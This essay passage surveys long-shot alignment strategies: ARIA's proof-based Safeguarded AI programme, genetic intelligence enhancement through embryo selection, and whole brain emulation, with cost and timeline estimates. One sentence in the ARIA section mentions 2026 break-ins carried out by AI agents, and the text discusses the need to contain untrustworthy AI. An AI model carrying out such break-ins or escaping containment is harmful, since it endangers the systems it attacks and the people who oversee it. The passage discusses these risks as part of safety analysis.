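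By the time that thesis appeared, Dalrymple had become technical advisor and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had replaced him as director. ARIA said its core mission was still to build mathematical tools. Under the new thesis, ARIA aims to let large groups of AI agents produce models, specifications and proofs that people can inspect, beginning with cybersecurity. In late 2026, it was backing eight security projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* reports a further call offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Those teams will work in eight-week rounds, and hired attackers will test each system the teams verify.

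Proving software secure is a safer bet with a smaller payoff. Secure software is valuable even if nobody agrees on gatekeepers, and the attackers should show within months whether the proofs hold up in practice. It might also have made the 2026 break-ins by AI agents harder. But under a threshold payoff, a pessimist who is nearly certain of extinction would give this work much credit only if better security could make the difference between survival and extinction, or allow time for something else that could.

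The programme has also come to depend on AI being trustworthy, an assumption that pessimists reject. Proofs were supposed to make it unnecessary to trust the AI that wrote them. Ammann still wants to avoid blind trust, but says that how much AI can help the programme depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. One of her open questions is whether to assume that the most advanced models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

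## Human intelligence enhancement

People who don't trust AI to help write the proofs that would restrain it can try to make humans better at alignment research instead. They think the quality of human thought is the field's bottleneck.

### Why smarter people might succeed

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is solvable but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a solution from something that only feels like one. They compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners kept mistaking a sense of insight for the ability to make gold.

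Proponents want researchers a step or two more capable than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks showed the effects it predicts. Someone even more capable might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident about unfamiliar problems.

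This claim is about judgement, which is different from a high IQ. Isaac Newton, one of the ablest people in history, practised alchemy for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they mean people beyond Newton's level, but there are no known examples, so they would be guessing that self-knowledge keeps improving as intelligence rises.

In a short 2023 statement (*I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get*), Yudkowsky doubted that thirty to fifty more years of work would be enough to solve alignment. He added that humanity would need "intelligence augmentation first", because this civilisation and its academic bureaucracy can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. His complaint is partly about institutions, and an enhanced researcher with a correct answer would still have to convince funders and officials of ordinary ability.

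Several critics replied that this was a worse form of the AI companies' own plan to hand alignment over to a smarter successor. Developers can test, monitor and restrict an AI in ways that nobody would accept for a person. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on modestly enhanced humans keeping the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They concede that a group in charge of building superintelligence might try to seize power. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. Another critic suggested a cheaper experiment, which is to train alignment researchers intensively for five or six years. Students commonly spend that long on two degrees, but nobody has tried it for alignment research.

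Yudkowsky and Soares think a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades. They don't expect these researchers to outpace the AI industry, so they think AI development would have to halt first. They are very uncertain whether the plan would work, but they recommend it as the most promising of several options that don't depend on AI.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher, now promotes reprogenetics, the selection or editing of future children's genomes. In his *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to help, he writes that enhanced people would not have to solve alignment. They might keep a ban on AGI in force, improve society's decisions or develop the next round of enhancement. They might also speed up dangerous AI, which he discusses in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025).

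### Choosing among embryos

Some clinics already offer a weak form of genetic selection during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and calculates a polygenic score. The score adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly large studies have linked it to a trait. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

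The expected gain over a random choice is

gain = Eₙ × s

where Eₙ is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve, and s is the standard deviation of predicted scores among siblings. Siblings show about half the genetic variance of the whole population. If a score accounts for a share r² of the population's variance in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, then s = 15 × √(r²/2).

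In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much selecting embryos might raise IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their calculations, they assumed that embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation (s) of 7.5 points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. However, an s of 7.5 requires a genetic score that accounts for half of all variation in IQ.

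In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a real polygenic score that accounted for 4.3% of the variation in IQ among 919 young Greek men. They paired DNA records at random, simulated each couple's embryos and chose the one with the highest score. The predicted gain was about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the number a typical IVF cycle yields. The formula gives nearly the same results.

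| Embryos | Gain if the score accounts for 4.3% of variation | 14% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 10 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 13 | 24 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, because improvements on the best so far become rarer and smaller. A more accurate genetic score helps more, but experts disagree about how accurate scores can become. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev says current scores explain 4.9% of the variation in IQ and takes 14% as the ceiling, based on a large study of siblings. At that ceiling, choosing from ten embryos would gain about 6 points, less than the 8 points by which one person's results typically differ between two tests a month apart. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, earlier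 estimated a ceiling of at least 33%, or about 9 points. Sibling studies tend to give lower figures for cognitive traits because they remove differences between families that can look genetic.

The newest commercial figure, about 7 points from ten embryos, is slightly above Gusev's ceiling. It comes from a reader's comment in Aporia, which attributes it to the online calculator of Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection. By the formula, a gain that large would require a score that accounts for about 18% of the variation. Because the figure is second-hand and comes from a seller, it deserves little weight until outsiders have checked it. Shai Carmi, senior author on the 2019 study, told Progress Educational Trust, in *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*, that bigger gains might be possible in about 20 years.

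These are averages, and individual children vary widely. Karavani and colleagues considered a future score that explains 15% of the variation, combined with all the information that the parents' own abilities could provide. The highest-scoring of ten embryos would then have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125 and a one in four chance of falling below the population average. They also tested a height score, which is much more accurate than any IQ score, on 28 large families with grown children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that the child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

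Selection matters for alignment to the extent that it adds exceptional people. Suppose a million couples each chose the best of ten embryos using a score at Gusev's 14% ceiling. If intelligence follows a bell curve, the number of children at the level of today's one-in-a-million minds would rise from one to about four. That would be good for science, but a million IVF births would add only about three such people, most of whom would probably choose careers outside alignment. Shulman and Bostrom also expected the effects of selection alone over 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)".

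A reader of *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's appeal to the effective altruism movement, pointed out that a charity working to remove lead from children's surroundings can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. That is a far better way to raise average IQ. Benson-Tilsen replied that he mainly wants more people of very high ability, and that the gains from removing lead stop once it is gone.

Even weak selection has medical risks. In its summary of the 2019 study, American Friends of the Hebrew University warns that gene variants linked to high IQ are also somewhat linked to anorexia. Benson-Tilsen answers that higher IQ tends to go with lower rates of most psychiatric conditions, though not autism, and that parents could also select against those risks. But each additional goal leaves less room to select for intelligence. Scores also work best for people who resemble the participants in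 the original studies, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains, so some families would benefit less.

Polygenic embryo screening is not standard care, and professional societies have warned against offering it yet, according to a recent review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. Another review, *Foretelling the Future* (2025), calls it experimental, with most of the evidence coming from models and very little from children born after screening.

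### Larger genetic changes

Producing the people Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would require methods for combining many small genetic advantages in one child. Most proposals begin with lab-grown eggs and sperm. A technician would turn skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, so a couple could have hundreds of embryos without egg-collection surgery. When Gwern surveyed the field about a decade ago, most of the progress was in rats and mice, with some in human cells. In August 2026, Benson-Tilsen described stem-cell biotechnology as the part still to be done.

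Choosing among hundreds of embryos would help only modestly, as the table shows, but lab-grown eggs and sperm would also make repeated selection possible. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the modern version in 2009. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm within six months or less, cross these to make more embryos and choose again. If every round added 6 points, ten rounds would add 60 points in about five years, without anyone having to grow up between rounds, but in practice the gains would shrink as the useful variation ran out.

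The final embryos would be less closely related to the parents. Scientists would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, or would have to devote some of the selection to removing harmful genes. Gwern guessed that the first set of embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million, though many families could share the cost.

Choosing whole chromosomes might give a large gain in a single generation. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of every chromosome, somewhat shuffled, and an embryo's high-scoring chromosomes usually come with low-scoring ones that cancel them out. If a laboratory could pick the higher-scoring copy each time, it would make 46 choices instead of one. With a score at the 14% ceiling and chromosomes of equal size, the gain would be roughly 20 IQ points, over three times the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos. Gwern estimated about 30 points but considered the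 method purely theoretical, because nobody knew how to read the DNA of an egg or sperm without destroying it.

Gene editing could add variants that neither parent carries. Children have already been born from embryos edited by He Jiankui, whom China punished, but he was not trying to raise intelligence. Each variant has a tiny effect on IQ, so an editor would have to make many changes safely. Editors would also need to know which variants cause the differences in IQ. A polygenic score can predict well without identifying them, by using nearby variants that have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with the causal ones.

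Benson-Tilsen wants parents to be able to have children with an expected IQ of about 175, close to the one-in-a-million level. He thinks this is probably achievable and safe after much more work, but he is still investigating how far the genetics allows. He cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* in which the effects of common variants kept adding up as far as about two standard deviations from the average, or an IQ of 130. He argues it would be strange if they suddenly stopped adding up just beyond that point. However, a reader cited the same paper's finding that rare variants with large effects dominate the extremes. Nobody has observed what happens when one person carries an unprecedented number of common IQ-raising variants.

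Repeated selection would also magnify any errors in the score. Gusev describes a study of British families in which the variants' direct effects on a child's IQ were negatively correlated (−0.59) with their apparent effects through the family. Researchers have no convincing explanation for this. Most scores mix the two kinds of effect, so ten rounds of selection could strongly favor variants that do not raise the child's own intelligence.

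Benson-Tilsen thinks reprogenetics probably doesn't need a trial that follows embryos to adulthood, because billions of living people already provide the data. This is reasonable for small changes within the ordinary range, but for a child with an IQ of 175 it assumes what a trial would have to establish. One of his critics noted that side effects could take decades to measure. Benson-Tilsen also expects safety to limit how far parents should push any trait, because some changes, such as too large a brain, would cause health problems.

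Many people object to enhancement because of eugenics. One commenter argued that the eugenics movement also promised too much, rested on poor science and appealed to prejudice, even though some of its supporters meant well. Benson-Tilsen defines eugenics as the belief that someone in authority should decide which traits are good, and wants parents to make those choices without pressure. Another commenter replied that the inventors of a technology don't control what governments do with it. Benson-Tilsen concedes that an authoritarian state might, for instance, force parents to have more obedient children, but he considers the worst cases unlikely.

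His answer to the charge of eugenics makes the plan less likely to succeed. He insists that a benefit to humanity must never justify pressure on parents, so nobody could require them to select for intelligence or require the children to work on AI. He also thinks wisdom, creativity and persistence would be harder to raise than intelligence, so he wants enough enhanced people that some will have these qualities by chance. The plan therefore needs many willing parents. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly explains why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

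In the US survey behind *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, about 80% of respondents approved of screening embryos for cancer or heart disease, while fewer approved of screening for traits unrelated to disease. Benson-Tilsen guesses that about 30% of the public would support raising intelligence. He hopes demand for healthier children will pay for most of the technology, because selecting for health and selecting for intelligence differ only in the choice of genes. Laws may still treat the two uses differently. In 2019, the UK allowed embryo screening only to prevent serious inherited disease.

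### Enhancing adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the long wait for children to grow up, and adults, unlike embryos, can consent to the risks. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents already make many decisions for children who cannot yet consent, but few of those decisions are as experimental or as hard to reverse.

Proposed methods for adults include drugs, gene editing in the brain, stem cell transplants and brain–computer interfaces, which connect electrodes in the brain to a machine. Benson-Tilsen knows of no strong reason to expect any of them to greatly raise intelligence in the near future. Adult brains have lost much of their early flexibility and have finished most of the growth during which they could adjust to a genetic change. The skull and the blood–brain barrier also make it hard to deliver cells, drugs or electrodes on a large scale.

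Research on enhancing adult intelligence would also be slow. A volunteer might need months or years after a treatment to develop new ways of thinking, and repeating intelligence tests would raise their scores even if the treatment did nothing. Scientists can test safety in animals, but no animal test reliably predicts an effect on human intelligence. For brain-computer interfaces, each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes might take several years, and a useful interface might need several such increases. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects adult methods to take decades unless someone funds them on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join such an effort.

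Benson-Tilsen has reason to defend the method he chose, and he admits he could easily be wrong. But his argument would hold even if adult enhancement is possible, as long as a series of failed experiments used up the 20 years that adult methods would save. Yudkowsky has told an interviewer that he doubts there will be time for genetically engineered people, so he has more reason than Benson-Tilsen to hope for a method that works on adults.

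### What a ten-year head start is worth

Benson-Tilsen measures the value of speeding up enhancement by the chance that AGI arrives during the years saved. Suppose that, in each year without AGI so far, there is a chance h that it arrives, and that its arrival means extinction unless enhanced people have already made the world safe. The chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. If safety comes in year 40 instead of year 50, the risk of extinction falls by

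(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

With h at 5%, this is 12.9% minus 7.7%, or about 5 percentage points. With h at 10%, it is 1.5% minus 0.5%, or about 1 point. Even at 10%, where half of the probability of AGI falls in the first seven years, the head start still has some value because AGI might take more than 40 years.

Forty years is optimistic by Benson-Tilsen's own earlier estimate. His *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) allows 20 years after the method exists for the first enhanced people to grow up and start work, then another 20 for ten successive research advances that take two years each on average. Safety in year 40 would therefore require strong enhancement to be ready now. If it were ready in 10 years instead of 20, the gain under this fuller model would be 3.2 percentage points when h is 5% and 0.4 when h is 10%.

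Both versions assume that the enhanced researchers eventually succeed. If the whole plan, including the biotechnology, the parents' choices and the research, has a 20% chance of working, every gain is a fifth as large. Extra funding must also be able to speed up the work. Scientists can't shorten childhood, so all the time saved has to come from the laboratory work before it, and Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that an acceleration of five or ten years may not be plausible. If extra funding made the method ready in year 10 instead of year 11, and the plan had a 20% chance of working, the risk would fall by about 0.08 percentage points at a yearly chance of 5%, and by about 0.01 percentage points at 10%.

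The entire extra effort would produce that gain, so each contributor would account for only a share of it. The gain is still large if the alternative is extinction, since 0.08% of the present world population is over six million people. Benson-Tilsen also argues that each newcomer matters more because so few people work on enhancement. But his headline figure depends mostly on the assumptions about success and speed, which have much weaker support than the arithmetic.

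### How soon AGI might arrive

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, partly because people define AGI differently. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records. Both medians use a demanding definition of AGI and assume that it arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

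The table turns these dates into constant yearly chances and applies Benson-Tilsen's simple formula.

| Forecast | Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Gain from safety in year 40, not 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2032 | 11% | 1% | 0.7 points |
| Benson-Tilsen's faster case | 10% | 1.5% | 1 point |
| Benson-Tilsen's slower case | 5% | 13% | 5 points |
| Institute's experts, 2050 | 2% | 43% | 8 points |

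In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen uses "AGI" to mean something that could affect the world as much as humanity has, and in the same way, by working out how to work things out. Forecasters may expect a system that can do most jobs to arrive much earlier than one that meets his definition, so the table probably understates the time available before AGI in his sense.

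Many people's beliefs about when AGI will arrive don't fit a constant yearly chance. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that present methods lead to AGI and that, if so, it has a 20% chance of arriving each year, but otherwise only a 2% chance. Their median forecast would be about four years away. A constant yearly chance with the same median would make the head start worth about 0.1 points, but these beliefs make it worth 1.6. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that present methods will stall, so the median date is a poor guide to whether enhancement is worth pursuing.

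Benson-Tilsen argues that people should take this possibility seriously. He thinks today's AI gained most of its abilities by copying the results of human thought and remains much worse than people at forming new concepts. He therefore rejects anything like 80% confidence in AGI within 15 years. One reader disagreed with his claim about copying, because reinforcement learning can produce skills that were not in human writing. The reader expected models from about 2031 to be able to start building their own successors, though perhaps slowly at first.

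Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, because the first enhanced children would still be at school or only starting work. By his formula, the chance of AGI within 15 years is 54% if the yearly chance of it arriving is 5%, and 79% if the yearly chance is 10%. The 10% figure therefore implies almost as much confidence in early AGI as the view he rejects, and makes it likely that reprogenetics would come too late.

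A halt to AI development would make the plan much more likely to finish in time. If governments could hold the yearly chance of AGI to 1% instead of 5%, the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI would rise from 13% to 67%. The ten-year head start would be worth about 6 percentage points, not much more than at 5%. Benson-Tilsen considers finishing enhancement a year sooner to be worth as much as making a pause last a year longer.

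## Whole brain emulation

Children with enhanced genomes would need about twenty years to grow up before they could work on alignment. An emulated researcher would start as an adult, with the knowledge and memories of the person whose brain was scanned.

### The safety case for emulated people

Whole brain emulation appeals to pessimists mainly because an emulation would get its values from a brain instead of from training, so its makers could choose those values by choosing whom to copy. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes (2023) describes the best case as a computer file that perfectly simulates a very clever and kind adult, and mostly just breaks if anyone alters it. A project could run many copies at high speed and let them take their time building an aligned AGI. Emulated workers might also do the jobs that companies want AGI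 for, which would make a ban on AGI easier to maintain.

At a thousand times human speed, an emulated researcher would have almost three years of thinking time each day, but the speed would not improve their judgement. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that today's researchers are poor judges of their own ideas, an emulated researcher might spend the extra time developing a mistaken idea in great detail.

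The argument also needs a very accurate copy. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes an emulation with the general abilities of a human from one with most of the memories and skills of a particular human. The safety case needs the second kind, because the project would pick people for their character. A copy could lose some of the original's conscience and still be excellent at mathematics. Old friends might notice the change in conversation, but they could not test how the copy would behave with far more power than the original ever had.

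Nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane at high speed. At a thousand times normal speed, a copy would live through the longest human lifespan on record in about six weeks. If an ordinary person took one minute to answer a question, the copy would wait nearly 17 hours, so it would mostly have other copies for company. Byrnes adds that an adult brain has learned to control a real body in the real world and may cope badly without one, although people do adjust to severe paralysis. A careful project could run its copies slowly at first, but it would lose much of the benefit of speed.

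Copies of one person would share that person's blind spots, and anyone who stole the file could make the same copies. One supporter of genetic enhancement considers emulations the more explosive technology because they could be copied within hours, unlike enhanced humans. People who understood how an emulation worked could also modify it so much that nobody could expect it to have human values. Byrnes imagines someone giving it ten times as many neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and replacing its natural drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price.

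### Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in 2007. In their plan, researchers preserve a brain, scan it in fine detail and reconstruct its wiring. They then work out how each cell and connection behaves, and run the result as software with a simulated body and surroundings.

An emulation has to reproduce the internal processes that cause behaviour, whereas a simulation only has to match that behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

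The plan assumes that details below some level don't matter. Programmers can emulate an old computer by keeping track of its bits, without modelling the electric currents in its circuits. A similar shortcut wouldn't work for a turbulent fluid, because its smallest movements affect its largest ones. If the brain is like the fluid in this way, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that an emulation would need to represent something between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two thought it might need the states of individual proteins, at least at first. Zanichelli and colleagues still list this as a central unresolved question.

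### How far each step has got

The table gives the position in autumn 2025, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, in several worms | About half | Crawling towards food |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
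| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking under way | About 80%, but slowly | Single circuits and reflexes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples in patients | Simplified tests of computing capacity |

To scan a brain, technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so researchers could copy a person only after death. Scanning a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data. The strongest compression demonstrated so far would reduce that to about 20 exabytes, enough to fill 20 million one-terabyte drives.

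Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first map of the worm took 15 years because the team had to trace neurons with coloured pens on printed images. Recent AI methods have cut the most important errors by a factor of ten or more, but checking remains slow for mammals, whose neurons are large and have complicated shapes. In the largest human sample, a cubic millimetre of cortex, people had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

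The next step, working out how each cell behaves, is much less advanced. An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet but reveals little about the chemicals they use or how strongly one affects the other. Scientists can learn more by recording a living brain, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The zebrafish recordings come closest, but at a few images per second they miss individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal.

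Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will prevent complete recordings of mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. They propose learning the rules by which structure determines behaviour in small animals, where scientists can measure both, and then applying those rules to brains that scientists can only map. A human emulation would depend on this method, which nobody can yet carry out reliably.

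Computing power is a smaller problem. Simulating a mouse brain in real time with simplified neurons takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. About seven of the largest AI chips of 2025 would provide 2 terabytes. If human neurons needed no more memory than mouse neurons, a simulated human brain would fit on 4,500 to 9,000 such chips, far fewer than a large AI company owns. Running it a thousand times faster would be harder, because the main hardware limits are memory and how fast chips can exchange data.

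### Why a wiring diagram is not a working brain

Scientists published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but nobody has built a model that reproduces its full range of behaviour. One reason is that some signals bypass the wiring. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. As Zanichelli and colleagues report, the signals often took different routes from those the diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Small proteins called neuropeptides carry many of these signals. The worm has more than 300 of them, and no simulation of the worm includes them.

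The wiring also differs between individuals. Up to 40 to 50% of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Researchers who want to emulate a particular person would therefore need a map of that person's own brain, and could fill in much less of it from other people's brains than if everyone were wired alike.

The best worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 neurons and includes a simulated body that zigzags towards food. Its makers checked only five representative neurons against electrical recordings. They then adjusted the connections until the network's overall activity resembled that of real worms. Many different settings might match about as well, so the resemblance doesn't show that they found the right ones.

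Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary neural networks on recordings of brain activity from 284 worms, without using data on how the worms' neurons are connected. The networks predicted a worm's brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If accuracy kept improving with data at the same rate, predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### The virtual fly of March 2026

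In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself, then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a body. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation research, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

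Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. Eon combined a brain model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 with another group's model of a fly's body. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's wiring. Each neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold.

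Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals between brain and body. Virtual dust landing on the fly, for example, activates the touch neurons of its antennae. Activity spreads through the wiring to neurons that trigger grooming in real flies, and a separate controller, trained to imitate real flies' movements, then moves the legs. Eon's team used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and set by hand how strongly each one affected the body. The team described the activity in the visual system as "decorative", because it hardly influenced what the fly did. The simulation largely left out learning, hormones and states such as hunger.

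Eon reported no measurement of how closely the virtual fly's brain activity or movements matched those of a real fly. The 95% accuracy that Futurism reported was for the earlier brain model, which had already reproduced feeding and grooming signals without a body. That earlier result is evidence that a wiring diagram and very simple model neurons can be enough to predict some reflexes.

Even people close to Eon objected to the word "upload". Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised Eon privately, said his most important advice had been not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked whether the model showed the activity pattern that tracks which way a real fly is facing, and how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve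 cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's account explained that trained controllers did the nerve cord's work.

*The digital sphinx*, a paper partly intended as a reply to Eon, connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body through adjustable layers, and used reinforcement learning to train those layers to make the fly walk. If a worm's wiring can drive a fly's body after such training, a virtual fly's lifelike walk is poor evidence that the brain model behind it is correct. The same problem would arise with a human emulation if its makers filled gaps in the copied brain with trained components.

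### Byrnes's doubts about copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom think people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. Emulation would require a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part responds to its neighbours. The economist Robin Hanson agrees, arguing that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly independent of the cell's other chemistry, as they are in the eye and ear. He expects scientists to understand those parts within a thousand years at most, but that bound is too loose to help someone who expects AGI within ten years.

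Byrnes doubts whole brain emulation because researchers keep finding that cells do unexpected things. When a baby suckles, certain neurons in its mother's brain release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes. This behaviour is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the cells. The model that did so, in 2008, had neurons releasing chemicals from the branches that usually receive signals.

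Another example is an animal that eats a new food, feels sick hours later and then avoids it. One proposed mechanism involves chemical changes in neurons that begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste and last for up to eight hours. A laboratory that tested each neuron for a few seconds would miss these changes.

In these cases scientists knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce, so they could tell when a model was wrong and keep improving it. Nobody has a comparable description of how a mathematician has an idea. If an emulated mathematician had no ideas, its makers would know something was missing but not what to measure next.

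Byrnes also questions whether copying parts is less work than understanding them, because the brain may have almost as many odd kinds of component as working circuits. He estimates that there are a few thousand different circuits at most, since only about 20,000 genes specify the whole brain and body. He therefore favours mapping a brain, working out how it functions, going back for any missing data and only then emulating it. The disadvantage is that the same knowledge would let people build brain-like AI without copying anyone, and he expects emulations to arrive a couple of years before such AI at most.

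He is not an expert on emulating worms, and he points out that one expert, Dalrymple, disagrees with him. Dalrymple, who later directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, had worked on emulating the worm and was still hopeful in 2023 about a crash programme to emulate humans.

One of Byrnes's readers proposed avoiding the biology. Researchers would film a mouse in a sensor-filled laboratory and train a neural network to make a digital mouse behave exactly as the real one does. A second network would then learn to predict such a model from a brain scan. This might be much cheaper, but it has the same weakness as the diary model. A copy that matches the original in every recorded situation may behave differently in a new one, and pessimists already worry about this with ordinary AI.

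### Costs, dates and the time left

The original project to map a worm's neurons cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The actual cost today would probably be higher because mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

Mapping one human brain for $10 billion would require cutting the cost per neuron from $100 to about 12 cents, an 860-fold reduction. The earlier 165-fold reduction, from $16,500 to $100, took about forty years. At the same average rate, the 860-fold reduction would take about fifty, though AI and new kinds of microscope could shorten that considerably.

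Most stated dates are for brain maps, which are only the first step toward emulation. In 2023, Byrnes wrote that it was not crazy to hope for a map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s if all went well, though he stressed that this was a weak claim. A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led the first map of a whole adult fly brain told him that even a mouse map within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. The engineer thought primate maps were feasible in the next few decades but firmly expected AGI first. Eon has a much bolder goal. According to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), it wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, although the largest detailed map covers 0.2% of a mouse brain.

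The median answer in MIRI's 2023 poll of its researchers implied AGI in about 2032. Even if someone had mapped a human brain by then, they would still have to turn the map into a working emulation. Suppose the first useful emulation took 25 years, which is faster than the cost trend suggests. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, there would be a 7% chance that it didn't arrive in those 25 years. If a halt to AI development cut the yearly chance to 1%, that figure would be 78%. Emulation is therefore another project that depends on AI development having already stopped, unless progress in neuroscience speeds up enormously.

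Such a speed-up is conceivable because the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Some supporters also hope that limited AI systems will do much of the neuroscience. This is less circular than asking AI to solve alignment, because researchers can check predicted brain activity in a fly against a recording, though they are unlikely to have such a recording for a whole human brain.

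### Brain maps without emulation

Byrnes makes a separate case for brain mapping that doesn't require anyone to finish an emulation. He divides the brain into parts that learn, such as the cortex, and parts that supply built-in drives, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The built-in parts produce the rewards that the learning parts respond to, including whatever makes people care about one another. If AGI learned the way a brain does, its designers would need to know how to give it similar drives. Byrnes wants scientists to understand the drives before they understand the learning, but most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning.

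He thinks detailed maps would help in the right order. A map of the cortex mainly records what one individual has learned and reveals little about how the cortex learns. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would help researchers trace hundreds of small circuits with specific jobs, though they would still need experiments to find out what each circuit does. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that mapping might be an exception.

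In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne also want maps of the circuits for reward, self-control and social behaviour, and complain that the pieces of cortex mapped so far don't include these circuits. They hope the maps would help people design better rewards for AI, to replace training based on human ratings.

How much this would help depends on what kind of AI comes first. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become AGI, so he thinks there may be time to use what researchers learn from the maps about human drives. Someone who expects AGI to come from today's models within a few years has less reason to fund the maps. Pessimists, who distrust training by reward in general, can also object that copying the brain's rewards might not produce human kindness.

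## How the odds of a long shot are estimated
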